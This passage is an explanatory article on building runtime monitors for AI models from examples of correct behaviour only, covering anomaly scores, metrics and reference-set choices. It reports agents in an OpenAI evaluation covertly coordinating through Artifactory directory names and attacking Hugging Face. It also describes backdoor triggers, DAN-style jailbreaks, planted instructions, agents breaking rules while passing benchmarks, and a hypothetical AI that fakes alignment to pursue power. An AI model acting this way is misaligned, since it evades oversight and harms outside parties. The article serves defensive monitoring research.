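# Monitoring model failures when only examples of correct behavior are available

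## Spotting failures after seeing only correct behavior

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another system while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems to have gone wrong. Developers usually build monitors for AI models by training a classifier on labeled examples of past failures. Sometimes they have only a reference set of cases in which the model behaved correctly, and the monitor has to flag new inputs, outputs or runs that differ from it. Statisticians call this a one-class detector because it learns from examples of a single class. Researchers have built such detectors for chat models, robots and software agents. "Failure" here means anything a model does that its developers or users would judge wrong, whether or not it looks odd.

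An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why such a monitor would be useful. The company was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents try to break into software, and intended each agent to work in isolation. METR, an outside evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents built the board by creating directories in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, and putting their messages in the directory names. According to METR, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install a package.

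OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry on an earlier message board to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. The company's technical report adds that the agents built this board with shared credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. Nobody could have trained a classifier on labelled examples of agents turning a package store into a message board before agents had done it. By July the lack of examples was no longer an excuse, because an internal team had seen message board activity in late May.

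OpenAI runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, and for its review it had improved its monitor on these very behaviors "using the hindsight of our investigation". The alert that led to the discovery, on July 19, concerned unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials.

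### Why the failures are missing

Failures can be too varied to list. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways one robot controller failed to put a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, it landed on the peg tilted up, down or only slightly, or the robot never picked it up. Tasks such as folding a towel or wiping up a spill can fail in many more ways. Xu and colleagues argue that collecting and labelling a full set of failures is slow, expensive and often infeasible. A classifier trained on an incomplete set may miss kinds of failure that the set doesn't include.

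Other failures are too dangerous to collect examples of. No developer would let agents attack an outside company a few hundred times to collect training data. Still others have not happened yet. Developers tend to train known types of failure out of the next model, so the failures that remain are disproportionately ones nobody has labelled.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary classifiers catch kinds of failure that are missing from their training data. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data from which they had removed seven kinds of failure. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, one guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of about 31% across the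 seven unfamiliar kinds. It caught 0.6% of the conversations in which an assistant lied about a missing or failed software tool, and none of those in which an assistant wrote insecure code. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the classifier had apparently learned that tool calls are safe.

Feng and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, more varied training data, by training on six of the seven kinds and testing on the seventh. This helped with a few kinds, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but for most it gave little improvement beyond what the similarity between test sets would explain. Their alternative is to add a second detector that measures how far a conversation is from anything in the training data. This detector needs no examples of failure, but it doesn't show which departures from the training data matter.

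### The parts of a monitor

Given a model and a reference set, the task is to compute an anomaly score for each new case and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is a number that rises as the case departs from the reference set. Erik Jenner and co-authors add in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that behavior on the reference set counts as normal "by assumption", and that a developer who had labels for the anomalies would have an ordinary supervised learning problem.

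Every monitor built only from examples of correct behavior has four parts: the reference set, the features it extracts from each case, the rule that turns those features into a score, and the threshold. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor in which all four are easy to identify. The agent it monitors serves simulated airline and retail customers by calling software tools. When the agent fails, it often fails silently, stopping before the job is done, raising no error, and ending with a fluent reply.

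The reference set consists of 64 runs that left the customer database in the right state. For features the monitor uses activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. It records them at each step, just before the agent acts. Call the activations at step $t$ $h_t$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs to several thousand. From the reference runs the monitor computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number in the list, and the score of a step is

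$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t - \mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Each step's score is the root mean square, over all activations, of how many standard deviations each activation is from its usual value. A typical step from a successful run scores about 1. A run's score is that of its most unusual step, so a single unusual step is enough to flag the run. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold at the score that 10% of the successful runs exceed. A more careful procedure, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from held-out correct cases in a way that bounds the rate of false alarms. The experimenters use failed runs only afterwards, to measure how well the monitor works.

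A builder can change any of the four parts independently, so it is hard to attribute a result to anomaly detection in general. A poor result may come from applying a good score to uninformative features, or from a reference set that omits much normal behavior.

### Measuring how well it works

The false positive rate is the share of correct cases that wrongly trigger an alarm. Recall is the share of failures that trigger one. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

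Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real failures, and it depends heavily on how common failures are. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs, of which 100 are failures, and a monitor has 80% recall with a 1% false positive rate. It catches 80 failures but also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct runs, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. If half the runs were failures, nearly all of its alarms would be real at the same recall and false positive rate. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor like theirs should rank runs for human review, not replace the review. Failures were far more common in their test corpus than in this example, making up 596 of its 660 runs.

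The most widely quoted measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The customer-service monitor reached 0.787. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced activations with a numerical summary of the run's text, keeping the same reference runs, AUROC fell to 0.551, barely better than guessing. Labels made little difference in the same study. Combining three signals with equal weights gave 0.859, and using labelled failures to tune the weights raised that to 0.862.

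A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that predicts from activations whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. AUROC averages over every pairing of a failure with a correct case, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few correct cases with the highest scores. If those few outscore all the failures, the monitor catches no failures at that threshold, even if it scores the other correct cases lower than the failures. This monitor was trained on labelled failures, but the same problem can also affect monitors trained only on correct behavior.

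Part of the trouble in that experiment was that Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but set the alarm budget per task. Each task had ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the budget. With a 5% false positive rate per attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts is 40%. False alarms accumulate in the same way when an agent is monitored step by step.

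Researchers can build a monitor without examples of failures, but they need some to test it. They use failures they have held back or provoked on purpose, so a published recall figure is the share of those failures that the monitor caught. The figure applies to unforeseen failures only to the extent that they resemble the ones tested.

A monitor's performance can also depend on what data it has when it judges a case. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish online from offline detection. An online detector judges each new case when it first appears, using only the reference set. An offline detector can also study the unlabelled test cases together. This helps because many new cases may deviate from the reference set in the same direction, and the detector can then give that direction extra weight. In the paper's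 experiments, offline detectors did modestly better on average.

Offline detection suits developers who can accept a problem occurring several times before they find and reduce it, while online detection is for failures that must not happen even once. Searching tens of thousands of messages in August was offline detection, but catching the May 12 note as the agent wrote it would have required online detection.

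### Unusual inputs, unusual mechanisms and failures

A monitor built from correct behavior can measure only departures from that behavior, while its users want to know about failures. The departure can be in the input or in the mechanism, the internal computation by which the model arrives at its output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), emphasizes this distinction because a model might handle an innocuous input in an anomalous way or handle an outlier normally. For example, a model that adds ten-digit numbers by the same steps it uses for two-digit ones is handling an outlier normally.

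Unusual inputs don't always cause failures. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language outside their training data. A guard model alone flagged none of them, but the same model combined with a distance measure on activations flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance measure reduced that to 7.6%, so this kind of false alarm takes little data to fix once someone notices it.

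A model can also reach a right answer by an unusual mechanism. Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from a second group, such as "Bob". The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. The reference set contained only Alice-type questions. One offline detector, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.806 on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer and 0.766 where it didn't, so it was no better at spotting abnormal cases when the answer was wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produced by a different mechanism from the usual one, so flagging a right answer reached by the faulty rule counts as a success, though a user who cares only about wrong answers would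 call it a false alarm.

Failures can occur on ordinary inputs. Another of the test sets that Feng and colleagues built pairs everyday prompts, drawn from the same source as the training data, with wildly flattering replies. A monitor that looked only at the prompts would miss these failures. Whether a failure can also come from the usual mechanism depends on how finely one describes mechanisms. The essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, describes a hypothetical AI that behaves well in training only because this serves its long-term pursuit of power, and later betrays its developers for the same reason. Under that broad description, the mechanism is the same in both cases. A description narrow enough to catch the betrayal would also cause the monitor to flag harmless new behavior. In the essay's example, an AI protects a diamond from a robber's swarm of nanobots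 by building its own swarm, so the diamond stays safe even though both the input and the mechanism are new.

The value of these monitors therefore depends on how often departures and failures coincide, which varies with the model and its work and can't be determined from the mathematics of the score. Even when a departure is a failure, somebody has to recognize it as one. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents sweeping network ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and the agents continued until their traffic knocked Artifactory offline on July 4.

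## Scoring how unusual a model's activations are

The customer-service monitor compares each activation with its own mean and standard deviation. It ignores how activations vary together, so it can miss a case whose activations are normal individually but unusual in combination. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation on correct cases is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A case at (1, −1) breaks this pattern, though neither value is unusual by itself. A case at (2, 2) is farther from the mean but fits the pattern. The customer-service formula gives (1, −1) a score of 1, which is typical of correct cases, and (2, 2) a score of 2.

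### Fitting a Gaussian

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. To fit it, the builder computes the mean $\mu$ of the reference activations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table that holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. At runtime the monitor computes

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

For a case $(x, y)$ in the example, this distance is $\sqrt{(x^2 - 1.8xy + y^2)/0.19}$. The distance of (1, −1) is $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.47, while that of (2, 2) is 2.05. Ordinary distance puts them in the opposite order, at 1.41 and 2.83.

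The formula comes from the multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions. A distribution's density at a point is the amount of probability per unit of volume there. Under a Gaussian, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus $d(h)^2/2$, so raising an alarm at large distances is the same as raising one at low densities.

$\Sigma$ is large, with about 8.4 million distinct entries for a layer with 4,096 activations. If the reference set has fewer examples than the layer has activations, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the formula is undefined. The builder can keep the variances and ignore the correlations, as the customer-service monitor does. Another option is shrinkage, which blends the measured matrix with a simpler one, such as a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the inverse exists and is stable.

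Real activations may also not follow a Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the Mahalanobis distance on 44 image classifiers. The usual version fits one mean per class and a single shared covariance matrix, then scores an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. With each threshold set so that 5% of familiar images would trigger a false alarm, the method missed an average of 42.5% of images from unfamiliar datasets. The miss rate ranged from 19.7% for the best classifier to 95.5% for the worst.

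They traced much of this variation to the length of the activation vectors. If the activations for a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, the vectors would all have nearly the same length, but in the classifiers where the method did poorly, lengths varied widely within and between classes. Long vectors received high scores whether or not the image was familiar, and unfamiliar images with short vectors were scored as normal. Images of a single color often produce small activations, which explains why the detector failed 10 of 17 tests with one classifier on simple synthetic images that should have been easy to flag.

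Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every activation vector by its length, both when fitting the Gaussian and at runtime. This reduced the average share of missed images from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved the result for 41 of the 44 classifiers. The same classifier now failed none of the 17 tests. Neither version has any settings to tune, so neither needs examples of failures for tuning. But dividing by length discards information, so a failure that changed only the length of the vector would go undetected. Performance is also still not very good, since the detector misses about a third of unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of familiar ones.

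### Neighbors, boundaries and random cuts

A nearest-neighbor score does not assume that activations from correct behavior follow a distribution of any particular shape, so they can form several separate clusters. The builder stores the activations of every reference case, and at runtime the monitor finds the distance from the new case to its $k$-th closest stored case, with $k$ often between 1 and 50. This takes memory and search time, and the score depends on how the features are scaled. In many dimensions, the distances to the nearest and farthest stored cases also become more alike, which weakens the signal. In Müller and Hein's tests, a nearest-neighbor score on length-normalized activations missed 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++.

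*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor of this kind, which recorded only whether each neuron in a late layer was on or off. It stored the patterns from correctly classified training images and raised an alarm when a new pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than $\gamma$ neurons. On handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images, the monitor with $\gamma = 0$ flagged 7.66% of images, and 10.7% of those were errors. With $\gamma = 2$ it flagged 0.6%, and 31.66% of those were errors, but the share of all errors it caught fell from about 69% to 16%. Cheng and colleagues used labelled mistakes to help choose $\gamma$, so the monitor wasn't built purely from correct behavior. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes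 a variant that stores each neuron's minimum and maximum values instead. This variant would pass (1, −1) in the example above, because both values are within their usual ranges.

Plain nearest-neighbor distances go wrong when some kinds of correct behavior vary more than others. Suppose the cases in one cluster are typically 0.1 apart and those in another are 1 apart. A new case 0.5 from the tight cluster is suspicious, yet it has a lower score than an ordinary member of the loose cluster. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around a case with the density around its neighbors. Let $r_k(o)$ be the distance from a stored case $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbor. The local density of a case $x$ is

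$$\lambda_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \max\{r_k(o),\, \lVert x - o \rVert\}\right)^{-1},$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest stored cases. The score is the average of $\lambda_k(o)/\lambda_k(x)$ over those neighbors. It is about 1 for ordinary members of either cluster and about 5 for the suspicious case. The choice of $k$ matters. If the reference set has only five examples of some rare but correct behavior and $k$ is 20, most of the neighbors of a sixth example will come from elsewhere, and it will look like an outlier.

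A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the reference set. With the most common choice of similarity measure, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2) - \rho$$

and raises an alarm when $f(x)$ is negative. Fitting determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$. Most weights come out as zero, so the monitor needs to keep only the reference cases near or outside the boundary. The builder chooses the maximum share of reference cases that may fall outside, say 5%, and also $\gamma$ (unrelated to Cheng's), which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If $\gamma$ is too large, the boundary shrinks to small islands around individual reference cases and nearly every new case triggers an alarm. If it is too small, the boundary becomes one smooth blob that takes in the gaps between clusters. With no failures to test against,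 it is hard to know which error one is making.

An isolation forest is a set of trees that split the reference cases at random. Each tree takes a random sample of the cases, cuts it in two at a random value of a random feature, and repeats this on each part. A case in a sparse region usually ends up alone after few cuts. If $\bar{\ell}(x)$ is the average number of cuts over all trees, the score is $2^{-\bar{\ell}(x)/c}$, where $c$ is the number expected for a random tree, about 10.2 for samples of 256. A case that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76. The method is fast, but each cut uses only one feature. No single cut separates (1, −1) from the correct cases in the earlier example, and among 4,096 activations a tree will rarely cut on the two that matter. The cuts also lie within the range of the reference data, so a case far outside that range falls in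 the same leaf as a case at its edge and gets the same score.

### Reconstruction, flows and perplexity

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The builder trains it on reference activations, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The network should reconstruct activations unlike the reference set badly, because it has only learned to compress patterns found in correct behavior.

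Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear version. For the two correlated activations, the best one-number summary is their average, so PCA reconstructs each case with both values equal to that average. It reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. It reconstructs (2, 2) exactly, but it also reconstructs (100, 100) exactly, even though that case is far from anything in the reference set. This happens because the score measures how far a case departs from the learned pattern and ignores how far the case lies along it. Autoencoders have a related problem, because a network with enough capacity may learn to copy its input so well that it also reconstructs anomalies.

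A normalizing flow estimates the density itself, without assuming that the activations are Gaussian. It is an invertible neural network $f$, trained so that the reference activations come out looking like draws from a standard Gaussian. The log density of a new case is then

$$\log p(h) = \log \varphi(f(h)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The second term corrects for the way $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $h$. Flows can fit complicated shapes, given enough data, and researchers have used them to monitor robots. They have also failed on seemingly easy tests. As Le Lan and Dinh (2020) recount in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, several groups trained density models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that they couldn't identify pictures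 of house numbers as outliers.

Part of the difficulty is that the point of highest density may not be typical. In a Gaussian with $d$ independent dimensions of unit variance, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all cases lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. If every activation at a step took exactly its average value, the customer-service monitor would give that step a score of 0, the most normal score possible, though real steps score about 1. A typicality test therefore flags densities that are too high as well as those that are too low.

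For text, a language model is already a density model, because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities over a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A monitor can compute perplexity on prompts or replies without access to activations, and gibberish has a noticeably high perplexity. Averaging hides short anomalies, though. If 199 tokens in a 200-token text each have a probability of 1/10 and the other has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is 10.6, compared with 10 without the strange token. Rare names and unfamiliar languages also raise perplexity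 when nothing is wrong, and a fluent reply to a customer has a low perplexity even if the agent never changed the customer's booking.

### Following an input through the layers

The scores described so far can be applied to the activations of a single layer, one of the successive stages of computation in a neural network. But an input may look normal at one layer and unusual at another. Researchers who study backdoors have therefore built scores that follow an input through the whole network. A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger.

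In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a backdoor that existing detectors missed because the activations of triggered and clean images were hard to separate by distance. Their detector, TED, uses the order of an image's neighbors instead. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit. The image resembles other stop signs in the early layers and moves toward the speed limit signs only deeper in the network. An ordinary speed limit sign has other speed limit signs nearby much earlier.

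To measure this, TED sorts the reference examples at each layer by their distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest one in the class the model predicted for that input. A rank of 1 means that the nearest example overall belongs to the predicted class. TED then fits PCA to the reference examples' sequences of ranks across layers and scores the new input by its reconstruction error. The method needs a class label for every reference example, so it suits classifiers better than models that write open-ended text.

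TED also needs a fair number of reference examples. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested TED on nine kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, TED's average AUROC was 0.870 with 20 reference examples per class and 0.692 with two. On traffic signs it fell from 0.952 to 0.650, and for one kind of backdoor it was 0.14, far worse than guessing. Ranks ignore absolute distance, so an input can be far from every reference example and still have one of the right class as its nearest neighbor. TED++ adds a distance limit at each layer, based on how spread out the nearby reference examples are, and gives the worst possible rank to any input that exceeds it. With two examples per class, this raised the average to 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.878 on traffic signs.

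*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models and needs no class labels. Its method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), builds on the observation that activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next. It hypothesizes that when a model misbehaves, its activations must change abruptly between some layers.

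LCF runs once per prompt, after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything. Let $h_\ell$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt. LCF computes the change between adjacent layers, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and scores it as

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each component over 200 reference prompts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the customer-service formula applied to changes in activations. LCF then standardizes the scores of the $L$ layers into a list $z$ and combines them with a Mahalanobis distance,

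$$D = \sqrt{(z-\bar{z})^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (z-\bar{z})},$$

in which $\hat{\Sigma}$ is a covariance matrix estimated with shrinkage. The two stages get around the problem of estimating a huge matrix. LCF ignores correlations among the thousands of components within a layer, and models them only among the layer scores, of which there are between 28 and 48. Two hundred examples are enough for that. To set the threshold, Min and colleagues scored each reference prompt with a covariance matrix fitted to the other 199, and took the value that 10% of these scores exceeded.

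Min and colleagues tested LCF on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they trained 14 backdoors, combining seven kinds of trigger with two behaviors. In one, the word "BadMagic" in a question made the model answer with an insult. LCF let through an average of 0.9% of triggered prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. The published averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are 4.2% and 1.3%, but each leaves out one backdoor, for which about 77% of triggered prompts got through. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. Min and colleagues excluded these two because the models had begun to give the backdoored response to clean prompts as well. If a model already misbehaves on the reference prompts, misbehavior counts as normal. Excluding such cases seems reasonable when assessing the method on hidden backdoors, but a user who doesn't know whether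 a model has a backdoor can't exclude them.

The same score flagged attacks that rely only on the prompt. It caught 92–100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI called DAN, and 62–100% of those with a softer role-play. It flagged every prompt with ordinary text instructions planted in an email or a coding question. When the planted instruction was malicious code inside a coding question, detection fell to 43% on Llama-3-8B, presumably because code is not unusual there. The largest deviations appeared in early layers for jailbreaks, mostly in middle layers for planted instructions, and often in late layers for backdoors. This supports monitoring all layers, though doing so did not help every model. Compared with monitoring a single layer near the end, it cut the share of missed backdoor prompts from 14.2% to 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 0.1% to 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B.

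False alarms are the main practical weakness. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10% but got 12–16% in the backdoor tests and 13–22% in the other tests. At those rates, a service that refused every flagged prompt would reject roughly one legitimate request in six. The monitor also needs reference prompts from the setting where it is used, because a general set of instructions did not transfer to email or coding questions.

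LCF classifies a prompt before the model replies, so it can't tell whether the model would comply with a jailbreak or refuse it. When Min and colleagues removed the jailbreak wording, leaving only the harmful request, LCF flagged 27% of prompts on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. A supervised detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the same requests for all four models, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them, but LCF's score captured little of it on the smaller models.

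LCF did little better than chance at detecting false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. Min and colleagues suggest that a hallucination, a confident false statement, doesn't start with an unusual prompt and may only become visible as the model writes. The way they fitted the score could also explain the result. They used cross-validation within the 817 questions and don't mention leaving out the ones a model got wrong, which were the majority for all three models. If they included those questions, they didn't test a detector built only from correct answers.

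### Every score assumes something about failures

Someone who builds a monitor from correct behavior may hope to avoid any assumption about what failures look like. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that this isn't possible for detectors based on density. Let $p(x)$ be the density of correct cases at a point $x$ in the feature space, and let $q(x)$ be the density of some other distribution, which stands for failures. Suppose a builder labels draws from the first distribution "normal" and draws from the second "anomalous", gives the anomalous ones $\rho$ times as much weight, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The best possible classifier calls a case normal exactly when

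$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} > \rho.$$

If $q$ is the same everywhere, this reduces to a threshold on $p$. So a density threshold is the best test if failures are spread evenly over the feature space, but there is usually no reason to think they are. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly assume an even spread, including mixtures of Gaussians and nearest-neighbor density estimates.

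Ranking cases by density can flag the wrong region first. Suppose two regions have equal volume, and region A contains 1% of correct cases while region B contains 0.1%. A monitor that ranks by density flags B first. But if 50% of failures fall in A and only 1% in B, flagging A catches five times as many failures per false alarm (50% of failures at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 1% at 0.1%). The best monitor would flag A first, but the reference set can't be used to determine this because it contains only correct cases. Real failures may well cluster like this, since a model that stops a task halfway, for instance, passes through many of the same states as one that finishes it.

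Scores that don't compute a density also make assumptions about failures. An autoencoder works if failures break the regularities it has learned, and LCF works if they cause abrupt changes between layers. Steinwart and colleagues suggest making the assumption explicit by choosing a distribution $q$, generating artificial anomalies from it, and training an ordinary classifier to distinguish them from the reference set. The builder can then compare detectors without any real failures by counting how many held-out correct cases each one rejects and how many artificial anomalies it accepts. How well this comparison predicts performance on real failures depends on how closely $q$ matches them.

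### Density depends on the choice of features

A problem would remain even if failures were spread evenly, because whether they are depends on how the builder measures the features. Suppose correct cases have a single feature $x$ that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Every value has the same density, so none is more anomalous than another. If the builder records $x^2$ instead, the feature carries the same information, but its density is $1/(2x)$, which is 5 for $x = 0.1$ and about 0.56 for $x = 0.9$. The second case now appears nine times less likely than the first, although neither case has changed.

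Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any distribution and almost any ranking of cases, there is an invertible way to re-express the features that makes the density follow that ranking. Re-expressing the features can also swap the densities of a normal case and an outlier while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. Even a model that has learned the true density perfectly from unlimited data can therefore rank anomalies in the wrong order. Typicality tests have the same defect.

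Their example is an image in which nearly all pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. A person would call the white pixels anomalous, but they have the same density as the black pixels, which are spread over a range of colors with a thousand times the volume. A density threshold instead flags pixels of a particular dark gray, which has the lowest density even though it is barely distinguishable from the black.

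Le Lan and Dinh concede that features are rarely chosen to mislead a monitor, and their theorem rules out a guarantee without showing that density scores usually fail. Rotating or rescaling all the features is harmless for density scores, because it multiplies every density by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. Mahalanobis distances don't change either, though nearest-neighbor distances do change under rescaling. But a neural network's activations come from training for some other purpose, so there is no particular reason for low density in them to match a person's idea of something going wrong. Mahalanobis++ keeps the same distance formula and gets its improvement entirely from changing the features.

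Dividing $p$ by a second density $q$ makes the score independent of how the features are expressed, because a change of features multiplies both densities by the same factor. However, it again requires guessing $q$. The relative Mahalanobis distance uses the whole training set for the second distribution. It fits one Gaussian per class and another to all the training images, then takes the difference between the two squared distances. In Müller and Hein's tests, it missed 41.8% of unfamiliar images on average, barely better than the ordinary distance's 42.5%. With length-normalized activations it missed 38.9%, while Mahalanobis++, which has no second distribution, missed 34.9%.

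## Choosing the reference examples and setting the alarm threshold

Every score described so far treats the reference set as a sample of correct behavior. Builders usually assemble it from cases whose outcome they can check, such as answers that match a key or runs that leave a database in the right state. But a correct outcome doesn't show that the model went about the task correctly.

### Right outcomes reached the wrong way

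*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the reference set as samples on which the developer knows the model behaves normally. Comparing outputs with labels can't establish that the behavior is normal. In the paper's example, a backdoored image classifier can answer "airplane" because the picture shows an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard, the backdoor's trigger. If a photograph contained both, the answer would match the label whichever one produced it. If that photograph entered the reference set, the monitor could come to treat the trigger's effect as normal.

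Agents can also reach the right result by breaking rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three agents on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Naagarajan and Streif used. An agent can pass τ-bench even if it skips an authorization step or describes a policy that doesn't exist. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes included a violation. The judge, GPT-5, also counted lesser faults such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, so these figures overstate the rate of serious misconduct. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for the newer τ²-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect score.

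Other runs succeed after a mistake. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a detector on runs labeled only by final outcome, though they note that later steps can partly make up for earlier errors. If an agent deletes the wrong file, then notices and restores it, the run counts as a success and the deletion becomes an example of a normal step.

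A builder who wants the monitor to catch unfinished tasks can use reference runs that skipped a confirmation. If the monitor is meant to catch rule-breaking, the builder has to check the process of each reference run as well as its outcome, because the monitor will treat violations that are common in those runs as normal. The extra check leaves fewer examples.

### How many examples a score needs

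Only 10 of the 58 Claude runs would pass a check for procedural violations. Ten runs may be enough for a simple score, because the customer-service monitor estimates only a mean and a standard deviation for each activation, and every run has many steps. Naagarajan and Streif refitted the monitor on random subsets of 21 successful runs from an earlier version of their data. AUROC was 0.842 with all 21, stayed above 0.81 with as few as five, and was 0.803 with three.

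A Mahalanobis distance needs many more examples. Its formula is undefined when there are too few, because $n$ examples span at most $n-1$ directions once the builder subtracts their mean, and the measured variance in every other direction is zero. With 200 examples of 4,096 activations each, at least 3,897 directions have no measured variance. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) gives this lack of variance as one reason such detectors do poorly with few examples.

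Having slightly more examples than features makes the covariance matrix invertible, but *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) points out that the estimated matrix contains too much error unless there are far more examples than features. Suppose there are 100 features that follow a Gaussian distribution. With the true mean and covariance, correct cases would have an average squared distance of 100. If the builder estimates both from 200 examples, those examples average 99.5, but new correct cases average about 204. With 1,000 examples, new correct cases average about 111. Because the estimates are fitted to the reference examples, a threshold based on those examples' scores would be far too low.

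One remedy is shrinkage toward a scaled identity matrix, as in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020). The blended matrix can take the form

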